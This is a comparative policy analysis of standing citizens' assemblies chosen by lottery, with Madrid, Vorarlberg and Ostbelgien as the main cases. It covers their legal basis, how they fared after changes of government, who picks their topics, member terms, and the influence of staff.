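Oregon's reviews stopped for lack of donations, and no legislator had to vote against them. Madrid's Observatory of the City, a body of 49 residents chosen by lottery, met only twice before a new city government dropped it. In the Austrian state of Vorarlberg, citizens' councils have run since 2006 and survived a change of coalition after the 2024 election, although the office that ran them did not. The details of the Madrid and Vorarlberg cases don't support crediting the law for the different outcomes, even though Vorarlberg promotes participation in its constitution and Madrid had only a city regulation.

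### Madrid's two meetings

Madrid's city council passed the observatory's regulation on 29 January 2019, four months before a municipal election. A different body, also called the Observatory of the City, had evaluated municipal services and published the results between 2006 and 2017.

Ganuza and Menéndez-Blanco, who attended both meetings, give the fullest account of the new body in *Did you win?* (2020). The city wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen households, and anyone registered at the address could accept. It received 1,135 replies (3.8 per cent) and held a second draw among these volunteers to choose 49 members and 49 substitutes. For this draw, the city sorted the volunteers by gender, five age groups and five areas of the city, which made 50 categories for 49 seats. It did not sort them by education or nationality. About 15 per cent of the city's population were immigrants, but none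 of the 49 full members were.

Members also followed city politics more closely than most people. In a questionnaire at the first meeting, 74 per cent knew Decide Madrid, the city's online platform for residents' proposals, compared with 34 per cent of the population.

The observatory's most unusual task was to examine proposals from that platform. Until then, a proposal needed the support of 1 per cent of residents, about 27,000 people, before the city would put it to a public vote. The observatory offered another route, in which its members would study the most popular proposals and decide whether to send them to a citywide vote. A simple majority was enough to send a proposal to a vote, but changing its text required 80 per cent, according to slides from the first meeting (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, *Observatorio de la Ciudad*, 2019). With all 49 members present, 25 people chosen by lottery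 could therefore have sent a question to the voters without going through the elected council. Neither Ostbelgien's council nor the Paris assembly has a comparable power.

Members could also report on any city policy and ask for a public hearing. They were to serve for a year, meet at least eight times and then be replaced by new members.

The observatory first met on 30 March 2019. Its members took up a proposal for a more child-friendly city and had half an hour to work out what they needed to know about it. City staff collected large amounts of material from different departments and passed it on unsorted. At the second meeting, scheduled for 8 June, members heard only from supporters of the proposal. Ganuza and Menéndez-Blanco saw very little deliberation. The members still rejected the proposal, so the observatory never used the power that set it apart.

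In the May election the left-wing administration lost its majority. The conservative Partido Popular and the liberal Ciudadanos took over the city, with support from the far-right party Vox. The next scheduled meeting, on 7 September, didn't happen. On 19 December the new executive proposed a draft regulation to repeal the old one. By then the city had ignored a schedule that was still legally in force for more than three months, and nobody had made it comply.

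The executive explained the repeal in the Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Proyecto inicial de Reglamento Orgánico por el que se deroga el Reglamento*. It was reviewing the city's participation schemes to design a new model based mainly on technology. It argued that the observatory had no place in that model because a 2016 ordinance defined the observatory as a body that informs residents about evaluations of the city's work, and that repeal would restore this original purpose.

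This is a weak argument. The 2016 ordinance described the earlier observatory, which the city abolished in 2017. With the 2019 regulation, the city deliberately created a different body under the same name. The executive did not complain about the new body's cost or the quality of its two meetings.

Ganuza and Menéndez-Blanco give a more political explanation, which is that the two governing parties thought the observatory duplicated the elected council's work. The news report the researchers cite dates from the day the regulation passed, so the parties were objecting to the body's design rather than its performance. Both researchers sympathise with the project but concede that its opponents were right to compare it to the council. Their explanation fits the timing better than the city's does.

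### What Vorarlberg's constitution guarantees

Vorarlberg's first citizens' council met in the municipality of Wolfurt in 2006, and the first statewide one followed in 2011. On 30 January 2013 the state parliament unanimously added a paragraph to the constitution committing the state to direct democracy through popular initiatives, referendums and consultations, and to promoting "other forms of participatory democracy".

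The relevant paragraph of Vorarlberg's 2013 constitutional amendment doesn't mention citizens' councils. The government's explanation, printed with the text in the Vorarlberger Landtag's *Verfassungsgesetz über eine Änderung der Landesverfassung* (2013), gives them as one promising example among others. The government also noted that councils have no direct influence on the affairs of state. It classed the paragraph as a state aim, which sets a goal and leaves the means open, so a later government could stop holding councils and still comply, for instance by funding youth participation.

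The unanimous vote is also weak evidence of support for participation. The same amendment provided for a new administrative court, which every Austrian state had to have by January 2014, so a legislator who cared little about participation still had good reason to vote for it.

Vorarlberg's general promise has the highest legal status, but the rules that matter in practice are in a guideline, which has one of the lowest. The state government issued the guideline in 2013. According to an article that BBE, a German network for civic engagement, published while officials were drafting it, the method was spreading and needed common quality standards. A government that disliked the guideline could presumably rewrite it without asking parliament, because it is the government's own document.

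A municipality, a region, the state parliament or the state government can convene a council. Under the guideline, residents can also convene one if at least 1,000 of them sign a request with their names and addresses. Residents first used this right in 2017. partizipation.at (2023), an Austrian website on public participation, describes a council on schools that associations of parents, families and pupils obtained through such a request.

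The petition protects against neglect, because residents don't have to wait for politicians to want a council. It protects less well against a hostile government, which controls both the guideline and the reply.

Sources give different totals for the councils held in Vorarlberg. *Uncertain future for mini-publics in Vorarlberg* (2025) puts the number at over 45 since 2006. Lutz and Lederer, in *Die Bürgerräte in Vorarlberg*, count about 60, and slides in the Zeppelin Universität's *Der Bürgerrat* list 11 statewide and 40 municipal councils. The counts probably come from different years. Even the lowest is several times the number of panels Ostbelgien has held.

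### A council of a day and a half

A 2023 council on care work shows how the petition route works. The state administration documented it in detail in *Care-Arbeit und Vereinbarkeit* (Amt der Vorarlberger Landesregierung, 2023). A citizens' group began collecting signatures on 1 March and handed over more than 1,880 in May. It was the fifth council initiated by citizens. The group and the state's participation office agreed on the question the council would consider, which was how Vorarlberg could improve conditions for childcare and nursing and make them easier to combine with a job.

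The office invited 1,200 people, and 36 registered. A second draw, which took account of education, employment, income and first language, selected seven women and seven men for the council. The youngest member was 33, and the lack of younger adults is a serious gap in a group discussing childcare.

The 14 members met on a Friday and Saturday in June. Their facilitators used Dynamic Facilitation, a method developed by the American consultant Jim Rough, in which the facilitator writes down every contribution instead of holding the group to a fixed agenda. By Saturday afternoon the members had condensed their notes into five themes with recommendations. They had no series of expert hearings like those in Brussels or Paris. Vorarlberg has introduced an "information month" before the weekend, during which members receive material, mostly videos, giving different views of the subject.

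Everything after the weekend served to test and extend the results:

- On 3 July the members presented their recommendations at a public meeting, the "citizens' café", where about 90 people discussed and added to them.
- Residents could contribute online for two weeks in June.
- On 13 July a "resonance group" of organisations that would have to carry out the ideas examined whether they were feasible. The same group had met in April to help finalise the question.
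- In the autumn, officials and other organisations added written comments.
- In December the complete record went to the state government, which had to decide on it and publish a reply.

The written comments vary in value. The department for youth and family mostly described what the state was already doing, including a family budget of €7.7 million for 2023. Another comment proposed looking into whether pensioners and people changing careers could join the state's voluntary social year, a suggestion that had been popular throughout the process.

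In its reply, the government tells members how it will deal with their recommendations. The administration describes this as a single response to the whole record, whereas an Ostbelgien committee has to justify each rejection separately and meet the citizens again. The councils are also very cheap. The care council cost €13,550, according to partizipation.at's *Bürger:innenrat* (2023), though this figure probably excludes the office's staff.

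### After the 2024 state election

The conservative ÖVP governed Vorarlberg with the Greens until the 2024 election, then formed a coalition with the far-right FPÖ. In spring 2025, the new government announced that it would break up the Office for Voluntary Engagement and Participation, which had organised the councils. The office grew out of an environmental information service of 1992. By March 2024 it was part of the department of government services (Amt der Vorarlberger Landesregierung, *Organisationsstruktur*, 2024), so the government could reorganise it without a vote in parliament.

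The official reason was to save money. The Greens called the decision a dismantling. *Ehrenamt künftig ohne Landesregierung?* (2025), a statement by IG Kultur Vorarlberg, the state's association of cultural groups, predicted lasting damage to volunteering and to youth and citizen participation.

In *Nach der Auflösung des Beteiligungsbüros*, Gamon and Lackner (2025), legislators for the liberal opposition party NEOS, asked state governor Markus Wallner what would happen to citizen participation. Wallner replied that the reorganisation would save 2.28 full-time posts, that the staff would keep their tasks in other departments, and that citizens' councils would continue. Lutz and Lederer had put the office's team at 8.3 full-time posts, so the saving was about a quarter of the team if that figure was still current.

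A council did follow within months. In March 2025 *Initiierung eines Bürger:innenrates für eine wehrhafte Demokratie* (2025), a motion by the opposition Social Democrats (SPÖ), asked parliament to convene one. The constitutional clause hadn't saved the office, but the SPÖ was able to cite it, along with the guideline, as the motion's legal basis. On 7 May parliament instructed the government to hold a council, the first parliament had ever called.

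The SPÖ had wanted residents to discuss how a democracy defends itself, in light of Austria's fascist past and the 80th anniversary of liberation from Nazi rule. The council instead discussed what democracy needs so that as many people as possible can help shape it and it stays strong and lively. Its official aims still included protecting democracy against current threats, along with raising turnout and involving young people, but the historical part was gone. The change may have been necessary to win a majority, since the motion needed votes from the governing parties. The new question may also just have been easier to discuss in a weekend.

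The government invited about 600 people, and 20 took part on 26 and 27 September 2025, according to partizipation.at's *Bürger:innenrat* (2026). Two participants later presented the results to parliament's legal affairs committee. The council cost €5,361, excluding staff. A unit for administrative innovation had taken over as host, but two members of the old team were still involved. Michael Lederer, who had run the dissolved office, was one of the two facilitators. Lydia Fischkandl helped organise the council and wrote the case description.

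So at least once, Wallner kept the promise that councils would continue, and the people who knew how to run them were still there. But parliament ordered this council, so it doesn't show how often the new coalition would convene one on its own initiative. The government's reply was due in autumn 2026, a year after the members met.

### Does a higher legal rank help?

Legal rank alone does not explain which bodies survive, since those based on a constitution or a statute have not always done better than those based on administrative practice.

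| Legal basis | Place | What the rules secure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| State constitution, with a government guideline | Vorarlberg | A general aim in the constitution; the procedure in the guideline | Councils continued after 2024, but their office closed |
| Statute | Ostbelgien | A council, a secretary, a number of panels and a response duty | Active under a new coalition since 2024 |
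| Statute | Oregon | A commission and space in the voters' pamphlet | Inactive since 2016 for lack of money |
| Parliamentary rules of procedure | Brussels | A lottery, joint deliberation and a written reply | Parliament approved a new committee after the 2024 election |
| Parliamentary rules | Wallonia | A similar committee, but no duty to take up its recommendations | One committee, with no follow-up after the 2024 election |
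| City regulation | Madrid | Membership, tasks and at least eight meetings a year | Two meetings |
| City council's rules of procedure | Paris | One draft resolution a year | No sign of a new cohort by December 2026 |
| Administrative practice | Toronto | A two-year term, set out in the invitation | Not renewed after 2019 |

Rules with higher legal rank are harder to repeal. Vorarlberg's clause can be changed only by a two-thirds majority in parliament. But the bodies in Oregon and Madrid stopped operating while their rules were still in force. A government can stop paying for a standing body or stop calling its meetings, and a constitution protects against this only if it imposes a specific, enforceable duty.

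Cross-party support better explains the contrast between Madrid and Ostbelgien. The two bodies were founded less than a month apart in early 2019, each shortly before an election. All the parties in Ostbelgien voted for the decree, including the Christian Democrats, who later joined the government. The parties that took over in Madrid had objected to the observatory from the start. Brussels also fits the pattern, since nobody voted against the committees in 2019 and they returned after the next election. Wallonia is an exception, because its opposition also voted for the committees, yet the only one held so far produced no results after the majority changed.

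A body may win broad support partly because it has little power. Parties can easily agree to hear recommendations they can reject. Madrid's observatory could have forced a citywide vote, and all the parties in a large city seem unlikely to agree to that. If so, advice to win over all parties first is also, in effect, advice to ask for less power.

A compulsory cycle makes neglect visible. If Ostbelgien held fewer panels than its decree requires, parliament would break its own law. Vorarlberg has no such minimum, so a government could let the councils lapse without breaking any rule, unless residents collected signatures. But Madrid's regulation required eight meetings in a year, and the city ignored it. Madrid's members depended on the administration for each meeting, and after the change of government it answered to their opponents. Ostbelgien's council, by contrast, is already sitting and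 has a secretary whose job is to organise the next panel.

The choice of host matters for the same reason. The Ostbelgien secretary works for parliament, whose staff stay when ministers change. Vorarlberg's office worked for the government, which broke it up within months of a new coalition taking power. But officials there had nearly two decades of experience running councils and could carry on from another department, whereas Madrid's observatory was only two months old when its founders lost the election. A host alone is not reliable protection, since Toronto's planning department had never promised a third term.

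Lack of money ended the reviews in Oregon and prevented a planned committee on mobility in Brussels. Vorarlberg's councils cost so little that abolishing one saves almost nothing, and the government cut staff instead. Low cost therefore gives a council some protection, but its staff need a secure budget.

### How severe the tests have been

Madrid is the only clear case in which opponents replaced the whole government that founded a standing body. The other changes of government were less complete. Oliver Paasch, who had pushed for Ostbelgien's council, still led the government after 2024. In Vorarlberg the ÖVP stayed in office and only its partner changed. Paris elected its former first deputy mayor as mayor, but the assembly still seems to have stalled. We don't yet know whether Ostbelgien's system is as robust as its admirers believe, because no government has yet wanted to end it.

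The eight places differ in at least eight ways, so nobody can work out how much each safeguard contributes. The bodies that lasted tend to have several advantages, including modest powers, experienced staff and friendly parties. The cases are more useful for identifying safeguards that don't guarantee protection by themselves, since a single failure is enough to show this. A statute failed to protect the body in Oregon, as did cross-party adoption in Wallonia and a compulsory number of meetings in Madrid.

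Vorarlberg's municipalities could provide a better test. They have held about 40 councils under the same constitution and in the same political culture, and their mayors and majorities change at different times. Comparing the municipalities that kept holding councils after a mayor left with those that stopped would help separate the effect of a supportive politician from the effect of the rules.

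## Who should choose the questions?

A standing body can outlast several governments and still achieve little if officials give it only easy questions. Whoever picks the subject and words the question rules out many possible answers before anyone meets. In Ostbelgien the Citizens' Council makes this choice, though a 2024 amendment guaranteed politicians a share of it. In Brussels, residents can ask for a subject, but parliament decides.

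### How a question limits the answer

The easiest way to control a panel is to keep a subject away from it. City officials who expect an awkward answer about policing can ask about street trees instead. A duty to respond doesn't prevent this, because officials only have to answer recommendations the panel has made.

A sponsor can also get the result it wants from a freely voting panel by offering too few options. Suppose a town has closed 40 streets near schools to cars, and the middle member of a panel wants 60 closed, with half of the others wanting more and half fewer. If the town asks how many streets to close, the panel will probably settle near 60. If it asks whether to keep 40 or go up to 78, everyone who wants more than 59 will choose 78 because it is closer to their preference, and they are a majority. A town that wants as little change as possible can offer 45 or no change, and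 the panel will choose 45.

Timing can make a good question useless. During Ostbelgien's trial panel in 2017, the government published its own early childhood plan while the members were still working on theirs.

Ostbelgien has rules against narrow questions. The *Themenaufruf*, the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft's rule sheet for an earlier call for topics, asks residents for an open problem that a panel could solve in several ways, and excludes yes/no and either/or questions. The topic should affect as many residents as possible, not just one municipality, and fall within the region's powers. If it falls outside them, parliament can only forward the recommendations to politicians elsewhere. The rule about powers is sensible, but it discourages topics such as pensions, which people may care about more than anything their regional parliament controls.

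Officials sometimes hand over a hard subject, though not always to give up control of it. Ecolo's critics thought the party had sent 5G to a Brussels committee to share the blame.

### Why separate the people who ask from the people who answer?

The case for two bodies comes from the fourteen international experts who designed Ostbelgien's system. Their *Proposal for a model of permanent citizen involvement in the policy-making* (2018) calls the division a separation of power within the citizens' process. Someone who will help write the recommendations has a reason to pick a question they already have an answer to. Under this system, Citizens' Council members can choose the topic but don't vote on the recommendations, and panel members can't put a favourite cause on the agenda.

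The experts wanted the council to set aside one or two weekends a year for choosing topics, with a legal expert to check which parts of each topic the region controls. They budgeted €11,600 for this, more than a third of the €32,000 they allowed for the council's whole year. Parliament, the government and residents could all propose topics, but the council would be free to ignore their suggestions.

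Wallonia's only deliberative committee shows what can go wrong without this separation. The committee began with a suggestion from Cap Démocratie, a group that wanted Wallonia to copy the Ostbelgien model. Aerts and Grandjean report that parliament then involved the group in redefining the question and invited it to speak during the deliberations. The final question was how to involve Walloons in decisions permanently, drawing inspiration "in particular" from Ostbelgien's dialogue. The committee recommended a permanent citizens' council inspired by that dialogue, according to G1000's *Deliberative Committee of the Walloon Parliament*. Its members might well have reached this conclusion anyway, but Ostbelgien's was the only model named in the question.

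In Paris, the same people choose the questions and answer them. The third cohort picked public participation from four possible subjects, then proposed more bodies chosen by lottery. Members may have chosen the subject because they knew it best. One cohort can't establish a pattern, but a separate council choosing the subject would at least have had to convince itself that other residents cared about it too.

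One advantage of the Paris order is that members join before anyone knows the subject of the resolution, so people can't volunteer because they feel strongly about it. In Ostbelgien the topic comes first. When the Parliament of the German-speaking Community publicised the seventh panel, on life in old age, in April 2025, it had to reassure people that they needed no special knowledge of the topic. Anyone invited could decide whether to take part based on their interest in it. But knowing the topic in advance also lets Ostbelgien exclude people with an unusually large personal stake in it, which Paris can't do during recruitment.

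Separation also means that panel members get a question they didn't ask for. Agora.Brussels' *Encadrer le choix d'un thème*, a guide for organisers from a Brussels citizens' movement, cautions that participants may not think such a question is important. The experts in Ostbelgien tried to reduce this problem by asking the council for broad, open questions. But broad questions probably lead to broad answers, and parliament's main complaint about the early recommendations was that they were vague.

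### Who can put a topic forward

The rules vary in who may suggest a topic and, more importantly, in who can turn one down.

| Body | Who can put a topic forward | Who makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien, citizens' panels | Residents and politicians | The Citizens' Council, with a guaranteed place for parliament's presiding board |
| Paris, resolutions of the assembly | The city executive, through a shortlist (second cohort) | The assembly's members |
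| Brussels, deliberative committees | Party groups, or 1,000 residents | Parliament |
| Brussels, climate assembly | The regional government | The regional government |
| Germany, federal citizens' councils | A parliamentary group, or 5 per cent of members | The Bundestag |
| Aachen, citizens' assembly | The city, through a published list | Residents, by online vote |

In Paris, the executive can in effect veto a subject by leaving it off the shortlist. The second cohort had a real choice, since homelessness, policing and advertising are all serious subjects, but it couldn't use the assembly's strongest power, writing a resolution, on anything outside the shortlist. It could choose freely only for its other work, which was on greening streets.

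The Brussels petition looks more open. El Herfi and colleagues found that residents generally don't need citizenship to use such rights (Vorarlberg, which limits its petitions to registered voters, is an exception). The threshold of 1,000 signatures is about one for every 1,250 inhabitants of the region, and Wallonia's threshold of 2,000 is even lower relative to its population. But parliament's rules allow it to set up a committee only "when it deems it useful". Residents who collect the signatures get their topic considered, but parliament can still refuse it. Even an accepted proposal may go no further, as happened with the one on mobility.

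Brussels has also tried to pass the choice from one group of citizens to the next. Accounts of its permanent climate assembly usually say that the members of one cycle help set the theme of the next. The idea is attractive because people who have just spent months on climate policy know what they had to leave out. They also have nothing to gain from choosing an easy question, since others will have to answer it.

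The previous members' choice of theme has no effect unless the government calls the next cycle. An ordinance of 7 March 2024 gave the assembly a legal basis, with 100 members and a secretariat at the region's environmental administration. But El Herfi and colleagues report that only the regional government can convene it. The minister behind it, Alain Maron, belonged to Ecolo. In October 2025, El Herfi and colleagues described the assembly as not yet fully established and its future as uncertain after the 2024 elections.

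### What Ostbelgien changed in 2024

The experts had recommended the original threshold of 100 signatures for residents' topics after Madrid's online platform received about 6,000 proposals in its first round, most of them poorly prepared. They wanted a low bar that would keep out proposals nobody else supported. They also wanted the council to stop counting at 100, so that collecting signatures wouldn't become a popularity contest that parties could influence.

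The threshold of 100 signatures proved too high, and the 2024 amendment removed it. In a region of 80,000 people, it amounted to one signature for every 800 inhabitants, a stricter requirement than in Brussels.

The same amendment gave politicians a firmer role, but the two published accounts of it differ. According to Velghe and colleagues, at least one topic must come from parliament's presiding board. Pesch reported that the board would be able to propose topics, and that the council would choose from three proposals. Neither account gives the wording of the amended article, which would determine how much choice the council has. A quota of one board topic in each five-year term would leave the council free to choose the other four, whereas a compulsory shortlist for every panel would leave it about as free as the Paris assembly.

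The two accounts are compatible if the board offers three topics and the council has to accept at least one of them during the term. The call for topics in November 2026 supports this reading. BRF reported that the council would choose the 2027 topic from residents' proposals, which it couldn't do if every topic had to come from the board. This reading is still inferred from practice, and the decree might let the board claim more than it has so far.

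Parliament reasonably wanted more contact with citizens and a way to ask their advice on subjects that would be political priorities in the following months. But the change reverses part of the original design. The experts had scheduled the choice of topics for late September, just after the head of government's annual policy speech, so that the council would avoid subjects the government was about to address that year. They wanted citizens to raise what politicians had overlooked, whereas a topic from the board is more likely to be one that politicians already planned to work on.

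All the parties in parliament sit on the presiding board, so the governing majority can't simply use the guaranteed topic for itself. This protects the opposition more than the council, because a subject that every party is happy to send to a panel is unlikely to embarrass any of them. Velghe and colleagues regard the council's power over topics as one of the main reasons citizens feel the process is theirs. They welcome the change if it gets citizens' views to parliament earlier, but warn that parliament's control over the agenda needs watching.

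### Where the topics came from

The first topic came from residents. In a guest article on the first panel for a German website on civic engagement, Enderle writes that the council made a public call for ideas in 2019 and care soon stood out. The council then worded the question itself, asking how to improve conditions for care staff and for the people affected. The question was open-ended, and parliament acted on at least some of the answers.

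Nobody seems to have published who first proposed most of the later topics. The two most recent, old age and spatial planning, could each have been the board's guaranteed topic or a resident's suggestion, so residents can't easily check whether the amendment has shifted control of the agenda. The council could fix this with almost no extra work by naming the source of each topic when it announces the panel.

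The method for the current call is more transparent. From 18 November to 18 December 2026, anyone living in Ostbelgien can propose a topic by post, email or online form. The council checks whether each proposal is admissible and publishes it on the dialogue's website, where residents can vote. BRF reports that the council will consider the number of votes when it chooses in the new year, but they aren't binding.

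The online vote brings back the popularity contest that the experts wanted to avoid. Proposals and votes have the same deadline, so a topic proposed on the first day has a month to attract support, while one proposed in mid-December has a few days. A school or a sports club can mobilise its members, but people who care for a relative at home have no such network. The vote also introduces the self-selection that the lottery is meant to reduce, because people who already follow politics are the most likely to take part.

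In Aachen, a German city just across the border, the online vote decides the topic and an advisory committee steps in only if there is a tie, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*. Officials can't easily manipulate the choice once the list is public, but whoever happens to vote online has the final say. Ostbelgien's arrangement seems better on this point, because a council of former panel members can notice that 300 votes came from one campaign and discuss whether the subject suits a panel.

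### Citizen control or relevance?

Officials may ignore recommendations on a subject they never asked about, because they have no budget set aside for it, no bill in preparation and perhaps no minister who wants the job. Wallonia's committee began with a suggestion from outside parliament and led to nothing, but the change of majority and the lack of any duty to follow up could explain that just as well. Ostbelgien's panel on care is a counterexample, because its topic came from the public and parliament still had to answer.

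When officials choose the topic, the number of recommendations adopted can overstate the panel's influence. A government that asks for advice on a bill it is already drafting can adopt many of the recommendations without changing its plans. To separate the panel's influence from the effect of the topic, researchers would need to record who proposed each topic before comparing what happened to the recommendations.

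A mixed agenda is a reasonable compromise if the shares are fixed in advance. Politicians would get timely advice on some subjects, and citizens could still force others onto the agenda. One guaranteed topic in five seems modest, if that is the share in the amended decree. It would be more worrying if the council began choosing safe subjects for the other four because it had learned which ones parliament handles willingly. Velghe and colleagues have noticed that formal procedures can lead citizens to believe they must stay within predetermined boundaries.

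The right to word the question matters almost as much as the right to pick the topic. The 2019 decree gives the right to word the question to the council. If this includes questions on topics from the presiding board, the council can broaden a cautious topic. For example, if the board wants advice on where to build new homes, the council could ask a panel whether the region should build on open land at all.

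## How long should members serve, and who keeps the memory?

Council members have to notice what politicians would rather leave out if they are to turn a cautious topic into a broad question, and most people need some time in the job to learn that. Long terms give them that time and let the people who start a panel see what became of its work, which took two years for Ostbelgien's sixth panel. Short terms let more residents take part and require a smaller commitment from each. One interviewee in *Annexe IV*, a collection of survey and interview answers about the Ostbelgien dialogue, thought a limited commitment suited young people because they find it harder to commit to anything long.

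Researchers disagree about whether short terms make a body harder to capture (Junius, 2025, *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*). The usual argument for short terms is that a lobbyist gains little from cultivating someone who will soon leave and has no election campaign to pay for. Critics answer that people who never face re-election also have little to lose by giving in to lobbyists. Junius cites research on American state legislatures in which shorter term limits moved power from legislators to organised interest groups. The comparison with citizens' councils is imperfect, because those legislators still had campaigns to fund. Newcomers to a citizens' council are also more likely to depend on the staff than on a lobbyist.

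### Terms in Ostbelgien, Paris and Brussels

Ostbelgien's 2019 decree set 18-month terms for the council's 24 members, with eight replaced every six months. Paris replaces all 100 members of its assembly at once. The first cohort served about 16 months and the later ones about a year. Toronto's panel members had two-year terms and also all left together.

The Brussels climate assembly has the shortest terms. It brings together a new group of about 100 people each year for three to four months, according to Democracy Technologies. In the first cycle, members' proposals went to ministers in June, who were to give their initial responses in September, well after the assembly's work had ended.

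It is unclear how long a council member in Ostbelgien serves now that terms are tied to the panels. BRF didn't report the new length, and El Herfi and colleagues still cited the 18-month rule in October 2025. Velghe and colleagues write that a third of the council changes after each panel. If that is the current rule, and Ostbelgien holds five panels in five years, a member serves for about three years, twice the original term. A member could then choose a topic and still be on the council for parliament's final report. The longer term would also halve the number of new council members, from 16 a year to eight.

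### What each renewal leaves behind

A council of 24 could replace eight members every six months, as under Ostbelgien's original rule, while an assembly of 100 could replace everyone once a year.

| Renewal | Council: members who stay | Council: newcomers | Council: original members left | Assembly: members who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Second | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Third | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

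By the third renewal all the original council members have left, but after every renewal at least 16 members have six months' experience or more. Once the pattern is established, each renewal leaves the council with eight members who have served for a year, eight who have served for six months and eight who are new, an average of six months. In the assembly, average experience drops to zero every year.

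Ostbelgien's voting rules give the members who stay a further advantage. With all 24 present, a two-thirds majority is 16 votes, so the 16 who stay can decide anything they agree on without a newcomer's vote. The eight newcomers need one more vote to block a decision. This matters less when the council reaches consensus.

Full replacement spreads the experience of serving much faster. The assembly gives 100 people a turn each year and the council only 16. A new cohort also has no earlier decisions to defend. Ostbelgien can accept slow turnover in the council because most people who take part do so through the panels, which each bring in a new group of about 30. For the seventh panel, parliament drew about 2,000 residents to invite, according to the press release *Bürgerdialog* (2025), twice as many as in the first draw. Staggered terms suit a body that has to follow up on several reports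 at once, but would add little to a panel that meets five times to answer one question.

### Ostbelgien's slow start

The first council could not renew itself in the ordinary way because nobody had yet served on one of the new panels. Niessen and Reuchamps describe a transitional rule under which eight members would leave after each of the first three panels. The six party appointees and two of the six members from the 2017 trial panel would leave after the first. The other four trial members and four of the 12 newly drawn residents would leave after the second, and the remaining eight residents would leave after the third.

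This made renewal depend on how quickly the panels met, and the pandemic interrupted the first two. The council started work in September 2019, according to Carnegie UK, and the second panel did not meet until March 2021. In those 18 months the ordinary rule would have replaced the whole council, but the transitional rule allowed one renewal at most. Velghe and colleagues confirm that it took some time for members to rotate properly, and that Covid made it harder for people to attend.

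The replacement schedule was probably a problem too, along with the pandemic. Replacing eight members every six months takes 16 former panel members a year, even if nobody drops out. Three panels a year would have supplied at least 75 candidates. With only one panel of 30 a year, more than half of its members would have had to agree to carry on, at least until there were enough former members from earlier panels. Replacing eight members after each panel instead would require only about a quarter of the panel to continue.

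Attendance at the second panel, on inclusive education, shows how small the supply could get. Niessen, Gebauer and colleagues (2022), in *Observation report on the second citizens' assembly of the permanent citizens' dialogue*, counted 24 members at the first session, 22 at the second, 13 at the third and 14 at the last. Only five of the final 14 were aged 55 or under. Most of those who stopped coming told the secretary they were ill with Covid or worried about it, though the observers thought social distancing and a tight schedule might also have put people off. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how many people drop out of a panel in normal times.

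They do show how heavy dropout limits a panel's ability to vote. The quorum for a vote is four-fifths of members, or about 20 people on a panel of this size, so the 14 who remained could adopt recommendations only by consensus unless the absent members had formally resigned. The observers suggested recruiting more people at the start, which the organisers seem to have done for the third panel, and postponing any session with fewer than about 15 members. That rule would have postponed the second panel's last two sessions.

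A draft paper by the same research team describes the council's own difficulties (Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*). The decree set out when parliament had to meet the citizens but not what the council should do in between, so members had to invent a way of following up. Because of delays, they were doing this for the first two panels at the same time. They felt overwhelmed and decided to hold no more than one panel a year, a pace that parliament later wrote into the 2024 amendment.

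The original limit of three panels a year looks unrealistic. Parliament took sixteen months to finish with the sixth panel's recommendations. At that speed, the council would be tracking about four sets of recommendations at any time with three panels a year, compared with one or two if it ran one panel a year.

Some members left out of frustration. During the follow-up to the first panel, several met an elected official to discuss the proposal on combining work with training, found the official "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage", and resigned. At the final session in parliament, they faced accusations of having given up. Gebauer and colleagues report that politicians then began inviting the council to committee meetings more often. The follow-up to the second panel passed without a similar quarrel. The resignations may have helped bring about the council's closer contact with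 politicians today, but the council also lost the people who knew most about that proposal.

### Where the memory is when members leave

Much of a standing body's memory is in its members' heads, and Ostbelgien tries to keep some of it by filling the council with former panel members. But serving on a panel doesn't guarantee that someone understands the system. Niessen and colleagues noticed that at the end of the third weekend, some members of the second panel still did not know what would happen to their recommendations. Velghe and colleagues add that for many people one panel is not enough to gain the confidence to take charge.

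Former panel members who continue in the council are also an unusual group. Gebauer and colleagues found that people who had done their own research on a panel's topic became especially invested in it, which led them to continue. A lottery among former panel members who want to continue therefore adds a second round of self-selection.

The same thing happens when a panel goes to parliament. Junius found that many members were too tired to come back for another day and left it to a few regulars, who were mostly older, highly educated men. "We did our work, and life goes on," one member said. An association of former members would probably attract the same regulars. This is a particular concern for Paris, where citizens follow up only if former members choose to use their right to do so.

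A council can also keep its memory in written records, which don't depend on members' stamina. Parliament publishes a final report on what it did about each recommendation, and the secretary suggested that the council keep a running list of its own. Such records preserve what politicians promised better than what the citizens wanted. Niessen and colleagues proposed that panels describe the current situation, the problem and the goal alongside their recommendations. A council member who was not on the panel could then judge whether a modified recommendation still serves its purpose.

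A recommendation can also outlast its panel by leading to a new institution. After the panel on inclusive education, parliament passed a law in 2022 creating an advisory board for people with disabilities, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. The board can continue even if the panel's members lose interest.

Facilitators also keep a panel's memory, and summarizing earlier sessions gives them a good deal of influence. When the first two panels resumed after their interruptions, the moderator summarized their progress and set the agenda accordingly. Gebauer and colleagues observed that these summaries focused on what the experts had said and mostly left out points the citizens had raised themselves.

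### Do the staff end up in charge?

newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019) reports that the experts who designed the model planned for one full-time employee. Junius describes the secretariat as a small team that is much more central than its designers intended. That description is based on 17 interviews from spring 2023, including four with council members and one with an official in parliament's administration.

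The clearest example is the choice of experts. The council formally decides whom a panel will hear, but the secretariat draws up the list, and the council had always adopted it. One council member explained that members meet only once a month for a small fee and don't want to do most of the work. The same member said that if the secretary manipulated the selection, the council might find it very hard to tell. The official was uncomfortable realising how much "subtle power" the staff had, and was glad that they answered to parliament as well as to the council.

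This doesn't show that the staff abused their position, and the council may have accepted every list because the lists were good. Four council members, recruited by convenience, are also a small sample. But Gebauer and colleagues independently saw the same dependence on the secretary when they observed the first two panels. The 18-month term also makes this dependence likely, because members would have been close to leaving by the time they knew enough to question a list.

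The lists do affect what panels hear. For the first two panels, the shortlisted experts came almost entirely from Ostbelgien, partly because the pandemic limited who was available. By 2023, the official told Junius, the panels relied mostly on experts from Germany, who had no stake in the region. This was probably an improvement, since local experts may work for the services a panel is judging, but outsiders know less about those services. A council that is serious about controlling its panels would want to make the choice between local and outside experts itself.

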